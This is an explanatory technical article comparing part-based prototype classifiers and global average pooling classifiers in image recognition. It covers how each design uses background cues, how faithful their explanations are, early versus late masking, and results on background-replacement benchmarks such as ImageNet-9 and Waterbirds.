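# How part-based and global pooling image classifiers differ in background errors and interpretability

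## How the two kinds of classifier turn an image into a label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as the thousand categories of ImageNet (a large public collection of labelled photographs) or two hundred species of bird. Almost all modern classifiers are neural networks. Developers train them on labelled pictures by adjusting millions of internal numbers until the network's labels mostly match the human ones. The human label names the object but usually doesn't say where it is in the picture. So if photographs of gulls often include water, and the water helps predict the label "gull", nothing in ordinary training discourages the network from using it.

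Most classifiers average their features over the whole picture and classify the average. Part-based classifiers first compute how strongly certain parts or typical patches, such as a beak or a wing bar, appear in the picture, and then derive the label from that. The researchers who build them mostly want explanations that a person can check. They also hope that a model that has to derive its label from parts will rely less on the background. This section uses a photograph of a gull flying low over water to show what each design computes.

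### Averaging over the whole picture

The photograph enters the classifier as 224 by 224 pixels. A backbone, the large network that does most of the computation, passes it through many layers. In a convolutional backbone, each layer slides small learned filters over the output of the layer before. The output is a feature grid, typically 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of perhaps 2,048 numbers. Each number roughly measures how strongly some learned pattern appears around that cell. Suppose the gull covers 12 of the 49 cells, and water and sky fill the other 37.

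Global average pooling takes the mean of each of the 2,048 numbers over the grid, 49 values at a time, and so leaves a single vector for the whole picture. A linear layer then scores every class. It holds one weight for each pairing of a class with a number in the vector, and the score of class c is

S(c) = w(c,1)·F(1) + w(c,2)·F(2) + … + w(c,2048)·F(2048),

where F(k) is the mean of the k-th number over the grid. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the largest wins. At no point does this calculation separate the gull's 12 cells from the other 37. Each cell supplies 1/49 of the average (and because both steps are linear, the class score is also the mean of the scores that the linear layer would give to each cell alone).

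*Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) introduced the averaging step to replace the fully connected layers at the end of most networks of the time. Those layers have many weights and tend to memorise the training set, while averaging has no weights to train. The network produced one grid of values per class, and the average of each grid went to softmax with no linear layer in between. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 10.41 per cent with averaging, 11.59 per cent with a fully connected layer, and 10.88 per cent with a regularised fully connected layer. Later networks put a linear layer after the average. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced the standard example, ResNet, which ends in global average pooling and a 1000-way linear layer.

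Averaging discards the arrangement of the cells. *Wise-SrNet* (2021) attributes lost accuracy to this and predicts that the loss will grow with the size of the grid, since each mean on a 16 by 16 grid combines 256 values. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of VGG, an older backbone, with averaging and a linear layer. Its error on ImageNet rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent, though they also changed some other layers. Nearly everyone adopted averaging despite the possible loss of accuracy.

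Every layer mixes each position with its neighbours, so after many layers a cell's vector can depend on pixels far outside the 32 by 32 patch beneath it. The region of the input that can influence a vector is its receptive field. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) gives mean receptive fields for several backbones, and the smallest, that of VGG19, still covered about 70 per cent of the image. A cell on the gull's wing can therefore carry information about the water, although the receptive field does not show how much.

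### Comparing patches with prototypes

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built the best-known part-based classifier, ProtoPNet, to identify birds in CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. ProtoPNet begins with the same kind of backbone (they tried VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), then adds two small layers that shorten each cell's vector to 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The grid is again 7 by 7, and the two designs differ only after this point.

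Instead of averaging, ProtoPNet compares the grid with a store of prototypes. A prototype is a learned vector of the same length as a cell's vector, and each species has ten of them, which makes 2,000 in all. For each prototype the network computes the squared distance d to every one of the 49 cells, and turns each distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + e)),

with a natural logarithm and a small constant e that keeps the result finite. With e = 0.0001 an exact match scores about 9.2. A distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, a distance of 0.1 scores 2.4, a distance of 1 scores 0.69, and by a distance of 10 the score has fallen to about 0.1. The curve is steep close to the prototype and nearly flat further out, so a few very good matches count for more than many fair ones.

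This gives 49 similarities per prototype, one for each cell, and the network keeps only the largest. Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, where the largest similarity was 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. With the same e, these similarities correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

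Finally, a linear layer computes each species' score as a weighted sum of the 2,000 maxima. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. If the nearest cells in the gull photograph are at distance 0.01 from the herring gull's beak prototype and 0.1 from its wing prototype, the two prototypes together add 7.0 to the herring gull's score. A tern's beak prototype whose nearest cell is at distance 1 adds 0.69 to the tern's score and subtracts about 0.35 from the gull's. A final round of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues did not want the model to classify a bird as a gull because it lacked tern features. *This looks like what?*, a survey by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), describes ProtoPNet's final weights as constrained to be positive, but the original paper uses only a penalty that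 shrinks the negative ones.

The network learns its prototypes during training, which rewards it when each picture has some cell close to a prototype of its own species and penalises it when a cell lies close to a prototype of another. Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest cell vector from any training picture of its species. This step gives the method its appeal, because it makes every prototype the vector of a cell in a real photograph. To display a prototype, they enlarge the map of 49 similarities to the size of that photograph and draw the smallest rectangle around the top 5 per cent of pixels. The user sees a patch of the gull, a patch of a training photograph, and a score for how similar the two are.

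Replacing the learned prototypes with real ones could change the predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the effect. The label stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the top two class scores differ by at least 2m·log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits the move. With ten prototypes per class, the required gap is always at least about 14 points, more than a single exact match adds to a score, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

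None of these steps gives the network the bird's location. The network compares each prototype with all 49 cells, including those showing water, and some prototypes end up representing background patches. Chen and colleagues prune those prototypes.

Zhou and colleagues argue that training with the average rewards a network for responding to every informative region of an object, while with the maximum, a strong response to one region is enough. The choice barely affected accuracy when they trained GoogLeNet both ways, with an ImageNet error of 35.0 per cent for the average and 35.6 per cent for the maximum. Adding a prototype layer affects accuracy more, a comparison Chen and colleagues made by training six backbones with and without the layer on the same images.

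| Backbone | Accuracy with prototypes (%) | Accuracy without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

They call the results comparable, which is a fair summary. But the two backbones that gained accuracy are VGGs, which normally end in fully connected layers. The four ResNet and DenseNet backbones, which normally end in global average pooling, all lost between 0.3 and 3.5 points. On this evidence, replacing averaging with prototypes reduces accuracy.

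Chen and colleagues cropped the pictures to the bird, using boxes that people had drawn, which removed much of the background before either design could use it. When they trained on full photographs, single ProtoPNets reached 72.7, 74.4 and 75.7 per cent with VGG19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161, about four to six points below the cropped figures. The drop is weak evidence about the effect of backgrounds, because the bird is also smaller in a full photograph. But ProtoPNet's headline accuracies were measured on an easier task than classifying the gull over water from a full photograph.

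### Other ways of building in parts

The idea is much older than ProtoPNet. Deformable part models, which dominated object detection around 2010, scored an object by matching a coarse template of the whole and several finer templates of its parts, and subtracted a penalty when a part sat too far from its usual place. They worked on hand-designed edge features. (The "deformable prototypes" that Narayanan and Bergen (2024), in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, describe are something else, a 2022 variant of ProtoPNet whose prototypes consist of small patches that can shift about.)

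One large group of neural models descends directly from ProtoPNet and shares prototypes between classes, since several species can have the same feature, such as a yellow breast. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) describes ProtoPool, which keeps a pool of 202 prototypes for all 200 species and learns which ones each species should use. ProtoPool also replaces the maximum similarity with the maximum minus the mean over the grid. A prototype that matched all 49 cells equally well would then score zero, as one for plain water might in a picture that shows little but water. A small, distinctive bit of background could still score high.

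PIP-Net (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) replaces the distances with a softmax that divides a total of 1 among the prototypes at each cell, which pushes the cell towards a single prototype. The model again keeps each prototype's maximum over the grid. The class weights cannot be negative, so an image with no relevant prototype gets a low score for every class, and the model can abstain.

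ProtoTree, introduced in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), changes the final stage by placing the prototypes at the branching points of a decision tree. An image moves down the tree according to whether it contains each prototype, such as a red beak and then perhaps a blue wing. The tree needs about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that ProtoTree can choose a label based only on features the image lacks. For example, it can call a bird a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, which many other birds also lack.

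Part-discovery models learn masks instead of matching single patches. *PDiscoNet* (van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) divides every cell of the feature grid among K parts and one background mask, averages the features under each part mask, scores each part, and takes the mean of the K part scores. It learns the masks from class labels alone, with extra training terms that favour parts that are compact, distinct from one another, and stable when the picture turns or shifts. PDiscoFormer extends the approach to vision transformers. Like an ordinary classifier, PDiscoNet averages over the grid, but it does so once per mask and leaves the background mask out of the score. With 16 parts it reached 87.49 per cent on the bird photographs, against 85.35 per cent for a plain ResNet-101 that van der Klis and colleagues trained in the same way. On PartImageNet, which mixes birds, cars, snakes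 and other categories, its best result was 89.00 per cent, against 90.81 per cent for the plain network.

Finally, some models, such as Part R-CNN, learn from human annotations to find parts before they classify an image. The bird photographs come with such annotations for 15 body parts. In the comparison that Chen and colleagues compiled, five of these models scored between 76.2 and 85.4 per cent, while one with no part stage scored 85.1. The models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle much, but human part annotations did not guarantee higher accuracy.

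These families share the same decision stage. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) draws ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on one diagram, with a backbone followed by a feature grid, a similarity map for each prototype, the maximum of each map, and a final layer. An averaging classifier could use the same backbone and grid. The backbone can also be a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches, lets every patch exchange information with every other, and produces one vector per patch. A designer can average those vectors or compare them with prototypes. "Part-based" therefore describes how a model gets from features to a label, not how local the features are. A transformer's features may not be local at all, because each patch's vector can include information from the entire picture.

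### Cues, shortcuts and what an explanation can show

A background cue is image content outside the object that predicts the object's label in the training data, as water predicts gulls. A texture cue is a surface pattern that predicts the label regardless of shape, so a classifier that relies on leopard spots may also label a leopard-print cushion as a leopard. A shortcut is any cue that works on the training images but fails when conditions change. If every ripe mango in the training images has a shop's sticker, a network can learn to rely on the sticker, and it will then fail to recognize ripe mangoes in an orchard.

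Shortcuts and background cues overlap but are not the same. The sticker is a shortcut on the object itself. Water behind a gull is fair evidence, which birdwatchers also use, and it becomes a shortcut only when the usual link between bird and background fails, as in a picture of a gull on a rubbish tip or a crow over the sea. A classifier can therefore depend heavily on backgrounds and still do well on test pictures from the same source as its training pictures.

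People who argue about part-based models often confuse three questions. The first is whether the model uses the background, which one can test without the model's explanation by replacing the water in a photo with a car park and seeing whether the label changes. The second is whether the explanation shows that the model uses the background. The third is whether a person who sees the explanation can tell that something is wrong.

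Chen and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet's final layer adds up the similarity scores themselves, whereas a heat map computed afterwards for an averaging classifier may or may not reflect how the label came about. They are right about the scores, but the rectangle shown to the user only marks where the best-matching cell lies, and that cell's receptive field can cover most of the photograph. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) show a case in which altering only the background outside the rectangle made the rectangle move. Van der Klis and colleagues claim that part masks let a user be more certain the model draws only on the indicated regions. For the same reason, this holds for cells of the grid but much less clearly for pixels.

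An explanation can therefore understate or overstate how much a label depends on the background. A model might depend on the water while its rectangle marks the beak, falsely reassuring the user. Or a prototype might plainly show waves but have a weight near zero, so the explanation shows a background that hardly affects the label. Even a faithful explanation helps only if the reader notices what it shows. ProtoPNet's full explanation for birds contains 2,000 patches, and Elhadri and colleagues report that people and models often disagree about whether two patches look alike.

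## What the two designs let the background do in principle

The last two steps of an averaging classifier are simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much each cell of the feature grid contributes to the label. The same arithmetic shows what changes when a classifier keeps only the best-matching cell, as ProtoPNet does for each prototype. But earlier layers have already mixed background information into the cells, so a designer who wants to exclude it must do so before the mixing starts.

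### The image score is the mean of the local scores

Write x(i) for the vector in cell i of a 7 by 7 grid, w(c) for the linear layer's weights for class c, and b(c) for a constant that the layer adds to the score. The classifier averages first and scores afterwards:

S(c) = w(c) · [x(1) + x(2) + … + x(49)] / 49 + b(c).

Applying the weights before or after the averaging gives the same result, so

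S(c) = [s(c,1) + s(c,2) + … + s(c,49)] / 49, where s(c,i) = w(c) · x(i) + b(c).

Here s(c,i) is the local class score, the score that class c would get if cell i were the whole picture. The identity is exact for the pre-softmax scores of any network that ends in averaging and a single linear layer. Zhou and colleagues used the same property to draw class activation maps, which show where in a picture the evidence for a class lies. Their network was trained only on image labels, yet its object localization error was 37.1 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent for a fully supervised network.

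Now suppose the gull is further away and fills only 4 of the 49 cells. The class "gull" scores 12 in each of those cells and 0.5 in each of the 45 background cells. A rival class, "pier", scores 0 in each gull cell and 2 in each background cell.

| | Gull | Pier |
|---|---|---|
| Local score in the 4 object cells | 12 | 0 |
| Local score in the 45 background cells | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mean over the grid | 1.44 | 1.84 |
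| Maximum over the grid | 12 | 2 |
| Mean, if one background cell scores 13 for "pier" | 1.44 | 2.06 |
| Maximum, if one background cell scores 13 for "pier" | 12 | 13 |

Pier has the higher mean score because background cells far outnumber gull cells. Each of the 45 background cells scores pier 1.5 points above gull, for a total of 67.5, while each of the four gull cells scores gull 12 points above pier, for a total of 48. With the same local scores, gull would have the higher mean once the bird filled six cells, so a classifier like this could recognise a bird close up and miss it at a distance.

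Taking the maximum instead of the mean reverses the result, 12 against 2. But if a single background cell, perhaps one with an odd reflection, scores 13 for "pier", then "pier" wins under the maximum, while its mean rises by only 0.22. Background errors can therefore come from many weak cells under averaging and from a single strong cell under the maximum.

ProtoPNet is in between, because it takes the maximum similarity for each prototype and then adds up the ten maxima for each species. A stray match in the background raises only the scores of the prototypes it resembles. However, similarity rises so steeply as a match gets closer that one near-exact match can outweigh three moderate ones.

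*Top-GAP* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) averages only the k highest local scores for each class. This gives the maximum when k = 1 and the ordinary mean when k equals the number of cells. In the gull example, any k from 2 to 23 gives the right answer in both versions. Choosing k is difficult because it amounts to guessing the size of the object. Nieradzik and colleagues tried a range of values and reported the best one for each measure, which a user without labelled test pictures can't do. According to *Multi-resolution Outlier Pooling for Sorghum Classification* (2021), the mean suits pictures with evidence spread evenly across them, and the maximum suits sparse evidence.

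The pooling rule also affects what the network learns, because the correction signal during training reaches the cells through the pooling step. The mean gives every cell an equal share of that signal, whether the cell shows gull or water, while the maximum gives it only to the winning cell. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) hypothesizes that training with the mean therefore makes a network respond to background that often accompanies the object, as well as to the object itself. Training with the maximum avoids this only if the winning cell lies on the object; if that cell shows water, the network learns from the water alone.

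Averaging classifiers also compare patches, but the comparisons are hidden. *Generalized orderless pooling performs implicit salient matching* uses the fact that the dot product of two averaged vectors equals the mean of the dot products between all pairs of cells (2,401 pairs for two 7 by 7 grids). With a suitable training loss, the class weights are a weighted sum of the training pictures' averaged vectors. A new picture's score is then a weighted sum of patch comparisons with the training set, including comparisons between backgrounds, such as water with water. In the paper's chart for bird photographs, background-to-background comparisons supply 42 per cent of the decision in VGG-M and 5 per cent in the deeper VGG16. The paper's text gives VGG-M's background share as 31 per cent, so the exact size is uncertain. Still, the difference between the networks suggests that the background's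 influence depends heavily on the features and not only on the pooling rule.

### Reading trained classifiers cell by cell

Because the identity is exact, one can skip the averaging in a trained classifier and read off a class for every cell. Karjauv (2026) did this in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* for five classifiers trained on ImageNet. EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional. Swin and MaxViT use attention, which lets a transformer's patches exchange information, and MaxViT combines it with convolutions. All five average over a 7 by 7 grid.

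ImageNet comes with boxes around the objects, and Karjauv counted a cell as an object cell if it overlapped a box. Each picture went through the network unaltered, then with everything outside the boxes covered, and then with the boxes covered. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Image label right | Right class in some object cell | Share of object cells right | Same, background covered | Right class in some background cell | Same, object covered |
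|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4 | 93.7 | 44.0 | 42.2 | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 94.3 | 33.7 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7 | 94.7 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin | 83.1 | 94.2 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| MaxViT | 84.7 | 94.8 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 90.3 | 37.9 |

ResNet-50 has the right class on top in at least one object cell in 94.3 per cent of pictures, but only a third of its object cells are right individually. Covering the background changes that share by less than two points in every model. So the object cells seem to get most of their evidence from inside the box, even though their receptive fields can extend well beyond it. (A box is a rectangle and usually has some background in its corners, which stayed visible.)

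Karjauv then tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to mislabel. ResNet-50 labels 7.2 per cent of them correctly, but in 38.9 per cent the correct class scores highest in at least one cell.

| Model | Image label right on ImageNet-A (%) | Right class in some cell (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.2 | 38.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 17.9 | 51.9 |
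| Swin | 18.0 | 51.1 |
| MaxViT | 23.3 | 56.9 |

Karjauv suggests that averaging causes many of these failures and that the grid still contains evidence for the right class, much as in the gull example. But Karjauv also warns that one correct cell is a lenient criterion. ImageNet-A has no bounding boxes, so the test can't require the correct cell to lie on the object. On ordinary ImageNet, ResNet-50 predicts the right class in at least one background cell in 28.7 per cent of pictures, even with the object covered. One can't subtract that figure from the 38.9 per cent on ImageNet-A because the two sets of pictures differ, but some of the correct cells on ImageNet-A may well reflect context. A different pooling rule might not correct these errors either, since it would have to select the correct cell without the label.

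The same leniency affects a comparison with ReaL, a set of labels that lists every valid answer for each ImageNet picture. ResNet-50's single label for the whole image is valid in 86.1 per cent of cases, and 92.0 per cent of all valid labels appear somewhere on its grid, but the grid allows up to 49 guesses per picture instead of one.

The last two columns of the main table report on background cells. Swin and MaxViT assign the right class to at least one background cell in about nine pictures in ten. When the object is covered, that rate falls by more than 50 points. Karjauv's explanation is that attention carries evidence from the visible object into background cells, and covering the object removes that evidence. The convolutional networks have a lower rate when the object is visible, and it falls by fewer points when the object is covered.

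The contrast is weaker in relative terms. EfficientNet loses 56 per cent of its starting rate, about as much as Swin (60 per cent) and MaxViT (58 per cent). ConvNeXt loses 37 per cent and ResNet-50 only 17 per cent. A correct class in a background cell is therefore poor evidence that the classifier relies on the background, especially in transformers.

The rate at which a model still predicts the label after the object is covered comes closer to measuring its use of background cues. For basketballs, this rate is 96 per cent in Swin and 98 per cent in MaxViT, apparently because the players and court indicate the label. The rates are the same for bearskins, the tall fur caps that usually appear with military uniforms.

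But covering the object can itself create evidence for its class. In ResNet-50, covering a jacamar (a tropical bird) raises the rate of "jacamar" in the background from 33.3 to 71.8 per cent. This could happen because the foliage becomes a cue once the bird is gone, or because of the mask itself. Karjauv tested these explanations on a single photograph of a garden spider. Covering the spider made some web cells switch from "spider web" to "garden spider". When Karjauv instead removed the spider with an image generator, the web cells stayed at "spider web". Adding the same mask to the spiderless picture made some of them switch again, whatever the mask's colour, so the mask caused the switch in this photograph. The result covers only one picture, but the same artefact could affect all the measurements with covered regions.

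Classifiers of this kind also have no class for patches without an object. The linear layer scores a patch of blank sky against all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and those scores count toward the mean. Discarding cells with weak evidence helps only a little. For ConvNeXt, one such filter lowered the rate of correct classes in the background from 55.2 to 45.4 per cent, but also the share of correct object cells from 58.3 to 54.1 per cent.

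Karjauv repeated the readout on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object categories, by training linear layers on ten fixed backbones. With the object covered, the right class still appeared in at least one background cell in 53 to 84 per cent of pictures. The plentiful context in everyday scenes could help explain this, but chance hits are also more likely with only 80 classes and, in six of the ten backbones, a grid of 196 or more cells.

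A network that uses averaging can still learn about objects. In an artificial data set, each picture showed three to five geometric symbols on a plain background of random colour, and the training label named only one of them, chosen at random. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures reached about 26 per cent accuracy on the image label, as expected from naming any one of the visible symbols. Yet 94 per cent of its object cells had the class of a symbol in the picture. For a small transformer, trained with a recipe that Karjauv describes as lightweight, the figure was 63 per cent. The background carried no information about the label, so the network could not use it to improve its predictions.

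All of this depends on the final layer being linear. When Karjauv gave a ResNet-18 a three-layer head, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 70.5 to 71.4 per cent, but the share of correct object cells fell from 52.8 to 16.3 per cent. The head may rely on combinations of features that exist only after pooling.

### Why transformers put object evidence in background cells

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, studied the same phenomenon with a different measure. They checked whether the patch whose vector was most similar to the whole image's vector fell inside the object's box. It did in 68.4 per cent of pictures for a ResNet and 42.7 per cent for a vision transformer.

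Shi and colleagues then removed more than half of the patches from the input picture, starting with the most similar ones. The transformer's accuracy did not fall, and sometimes rose slightly. Removing the least similar patches reduced accuracy sharply. They call this "lazy aggregation" and describe the background patches as shortcuts. By their own evidence, though, the network's accuracy mostly didn't depend on the pixels in those patches, and the network had moved information about the object into the patches' representations.

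They attribute this to the combination of image-level labels and unrestricted attention. When they limited attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer, the share of pictures with the top patch on the object rose from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent, while accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. Using larger patches, which leaves fewer background patches, raised the share from 44 to 52 per cent and lowered accuracy by seven points. The window result is stronger evidence, because even a randomly chosen patch would land on the object more often when there are fewer background patches.

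Changing the pooling rule was less demanding. For each number in the vectors, Shi and colleagues averaged only the patches where a smoothing filter changed that number least. Using 7 of 49 patches instead of the plain mean raised the accuracy of a transformer trained on labels from 64.3 to 64.8 per cent, and its score on a standard test of locating objects from 15.3 to 32.1. Pooling evidently affects where a transformer stores object information much more than it affects accuracy.

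*Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why training leads there, using a simplified model with one attention layer followed by averaging and a linear layer. Background patches look nearly the same in every picture, while object patches vary a lot. The update to the attention weights splits into a background term and an object term. The background term points the same way for every picture, so its total over t training steps grows in proportion to t. The object term fluctuates and partly cancels, so its total grows only with the square root of t.

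This argument is a sketch, not a proof. Bai and colleagues leave the prediction error out of the comparison, although it multiplies both terms and can change sign from picture to picture. The object term also has a non-zero average, so part of it should accumulate steadily too. Their measurements on chest X-rays are still consistent with the conclusion. On average, a patch showing a collapsed lung scored higher than a background patch only 29 per cent of the time in a standard transformer, and 67 per cent of the time in a ResNet-50.

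### Why selecting parts does not exclude the background

Part-based classifiers discard most of the grid. ProtoPNet keeps only the best-matching cell for each prototype, and PDiscoNet leaves its background mask out of the score. Even so, the background can still affect the score.

The vectors of the remaining cells may already contain background information, because the cells have wide receptive fields. Nieradzik and colleagues measured how strongly a cell responds to small changes in the input pixels. In standard convolutional networks, corner cells responded about as strongly as central ones, although the object is usually in the centre. This measurement doesn't identify which pixels the corner cells respond to. Karjauv found that object cells mostly kept their class when the background was removed, which suggests that the mixing of background information into object cells can be mild on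 ordinary photographs. It could still matter when the background is misleading.

Many models also use soft masks, which give each cell a weight between 0 and 1. If a mask gives the distant gull's 4 cells a weight of 0.95 each and the 45 background cells 0.05 each, the background still holds 2.25 of the total weight of 6.05, or 37 per cent.

Class labels don't identify which patches belong to the object, so training on them rewards any patch that predicts the class. In Waterbirds, a data set built to test for background cues, the type of bird matches the background in 95 per cent of training pictures. A prototype that detects only water would therefore get 95 per cent of them right, and a beak prototype would have to exceed that accuracy to do better. ProtoPNet's extra training terms don't change this, since they too depend only on the class label.

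Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, give the name late masking to the usual way of applying a mask:

y = g( h_p(x) ⊙ h_s(x) ).

Here x is the picture, h_p computes the feature grid, h_s computes the mask, ⊙ multiplies the two cell by cell, and g turns the result into class scores y. Because h_p processes the whole picture, the gull's cells can carry information from the water. Even a perfect mask, with exact zeros everywhere outside the gull, removes only the background cells and leaves that information in place. In tests on birds, Aniraj and colleagues found late masking weaker than early masking even with ground-truth masks.

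### Masking before the image mixes

Early masking changes the order. A selector first divides the picture's patches into those to keep, with s(i) = 1, and those to remove, with s(i) = 0. A second network, the predictor, then computes its features from the kept patches only:

y = g( h_p(x, s) ).

Aniraj and colleagues build this into a vision transformer by changing its attention step. In each layer, every patch produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The products of queries and keys determine how much each patch draws on every other patch's value. The modified step is

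Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ/√D + M ) V,

where D is the length of the vectors, and the mask M has the entries

M(i,j) = −∞ if s(i) = 0 or s(j) = 0, and M(i,j) = 0 otherwise.

Softmax raises e to the power of each entry and divides by the total. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, a removed patch gets a weight of exactly zero. Suppose a gull patch has an entry of 1 for another gull patch and 3 for a water patch. The water patch would supply 88 per cent of the result without the mask, and the other gull patch supplies all of it once the mask is applied. The mask has to apply in every layer, because a single unmasked layer would let information from the water patches reach the gull patches. Masking also avoids painting over the background with a filler colour, which can create artefacts like those in the spider photograph.

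The selector is PDiscoFormer, the transformer version of PDiscoNet, and the parts it discovers together form the kept region. Aniraj and colleagues round its soft masks to 0 or 1. Rounding blocks the training signal, so to train both networks together they use the rounded mask to compute the prediction and the soft mask to compute the training updates. In their tests, returning to late masking worsened results far more than returning to soft masks, so early mixing seems to let through more background information than soft masks do. The extra network increases the computation per picture by roughly 30 per cent if the object covers 30 per cent of the patches.

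Early masking guarantees that, for a given mask, no change to the removed patches can alter the prediction. However, a transformer's patches are small squares, so those along the gull's outline also contain some water, which stays in the input.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the choice of mask. The selector still processes the whole picture, so replacing the water with a car park can change which patches it keeps, and therefore the label. The selector can also keep spurious regions, which the predictor then receives as if they were part of the object. In a cat-versus-dog task where most of the training cats were indoors, one of eight learned parts captured indoor scenery. On chest X-rays, one part covered the middle of the chest, where this kind of collapsed lung rarely shows but drainage tubes often do.

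A selector could even pass on the label through the shape of the mask, for example by keeping the left half of the bird when the background is water and the right half when it is land. The predictor could then learn to use that pattern without receiving any of the background. Aniraj and colleagues cite earlier work that found such encoding in jointly trained selectors and predictors. Their selector is trained with additional terms that favour distinct parts with a consistent meaning across pictures, which makes such a code harder to learn but doesn't rule it out.

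## Accuracy when the background is replaced or removed

A classifier that relies only on the gull should return "gull" whether the bird is over water, in a car park or on plain black. Researchers check this by editing photographs, or by choosing test pictures in which the usual link between object and background fails. The closest comparison of the two designs used birds pasted onto foreign backgrounds. A part-based model labelled 76.0 per cent of them correctly, and a global model, which derives the label from one vector for the whole picture, scored 76.6 per cent with the same frozen backbone. A model that masked out the background before computing its final features reached 86.1 per cent. Accuracy in that test therefore depended heavily on where the mask was applied, and the part stage alone made little difference.

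### How the tests work

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9 by sorting part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 450 test pictures in each. They removed objects with the human-drawn boxes, or cut them out with GrabCut, a program that traces an object's outline, and made these versions of every picture:

| Version | Object | Background |
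|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from a picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a picture of the next class in the list |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | black box | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | box filled with copies of the background | unchanged |

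Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and odd lighting, which may themselves cause errors. Mixed-Same controls for this because its pictures have the same rough edges as those in Mixed-Rand, and the two sets differ only in whether the background fits the class. The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Waterbirds sorts the birds in the CUB photographs into two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, and pastes them onto scenes of water or land. In training, 95 per cent of the birds are on the matching background. In testing, each type of bird appears equally often on both. A classifier that used only the background would do well in training but get only 50 per cent right in testing, and none right in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. A harder version matches bird and background in all the training pictures, so either one predicts the label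 equally well.

Waterbird200 keeps all 200 species, puts the birds from the CUB photographs on misleading backgrounds, and tests models trained on the unaltered photographs. It therefore measures how much a model has come to depend on birds' natural backgrounds, whereas Waterbirds uses an artificial link between bird and background. TravelingBirds also creates an artificial link by giving each species its own type of scene in training, then shuffles the scenes for the test.

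MetaShift uses natural photographs rather than pasted images. In its cat-versus-dog task, most training dogs are outdoors, most training cats are indoors, and all the test pictures are indoors, which makes dogs the harder class. Natural photographs give less control than pasted images, since an indoor dog may also differ from an outdoor one in pose, lighting or size.

### ImageNet-9 in 2020

Xiao and colleagues found a gap of 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on ImageNet pictures from the nine classes. ResNet-50 was trained both ways, and its results (in per cent) show what the gap does and doesn't measure.

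| ResNet-50 | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8 | 43.6 |

The two networks are equally accurate on unedited pictures, so ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal that the second uses the background much more. With the object removed, the second network still names its class in 43.6 per cent of pictures, compared with 11 per cent by guessing. But the two are also about equally accurate on random backgrounds (Mixed-Rand). Nearly all the difference in the gap comes from the second network's higher accuracy on Mixed-Same. A large gap shows that a model uses the background, but whether the model recognises the object less well without it has to be judged from Mixed-Rand accuracy.

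Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet reduces dependence on the background. They varied the number of training images and how fine-grained the classes were, but neither seemed to account for it.

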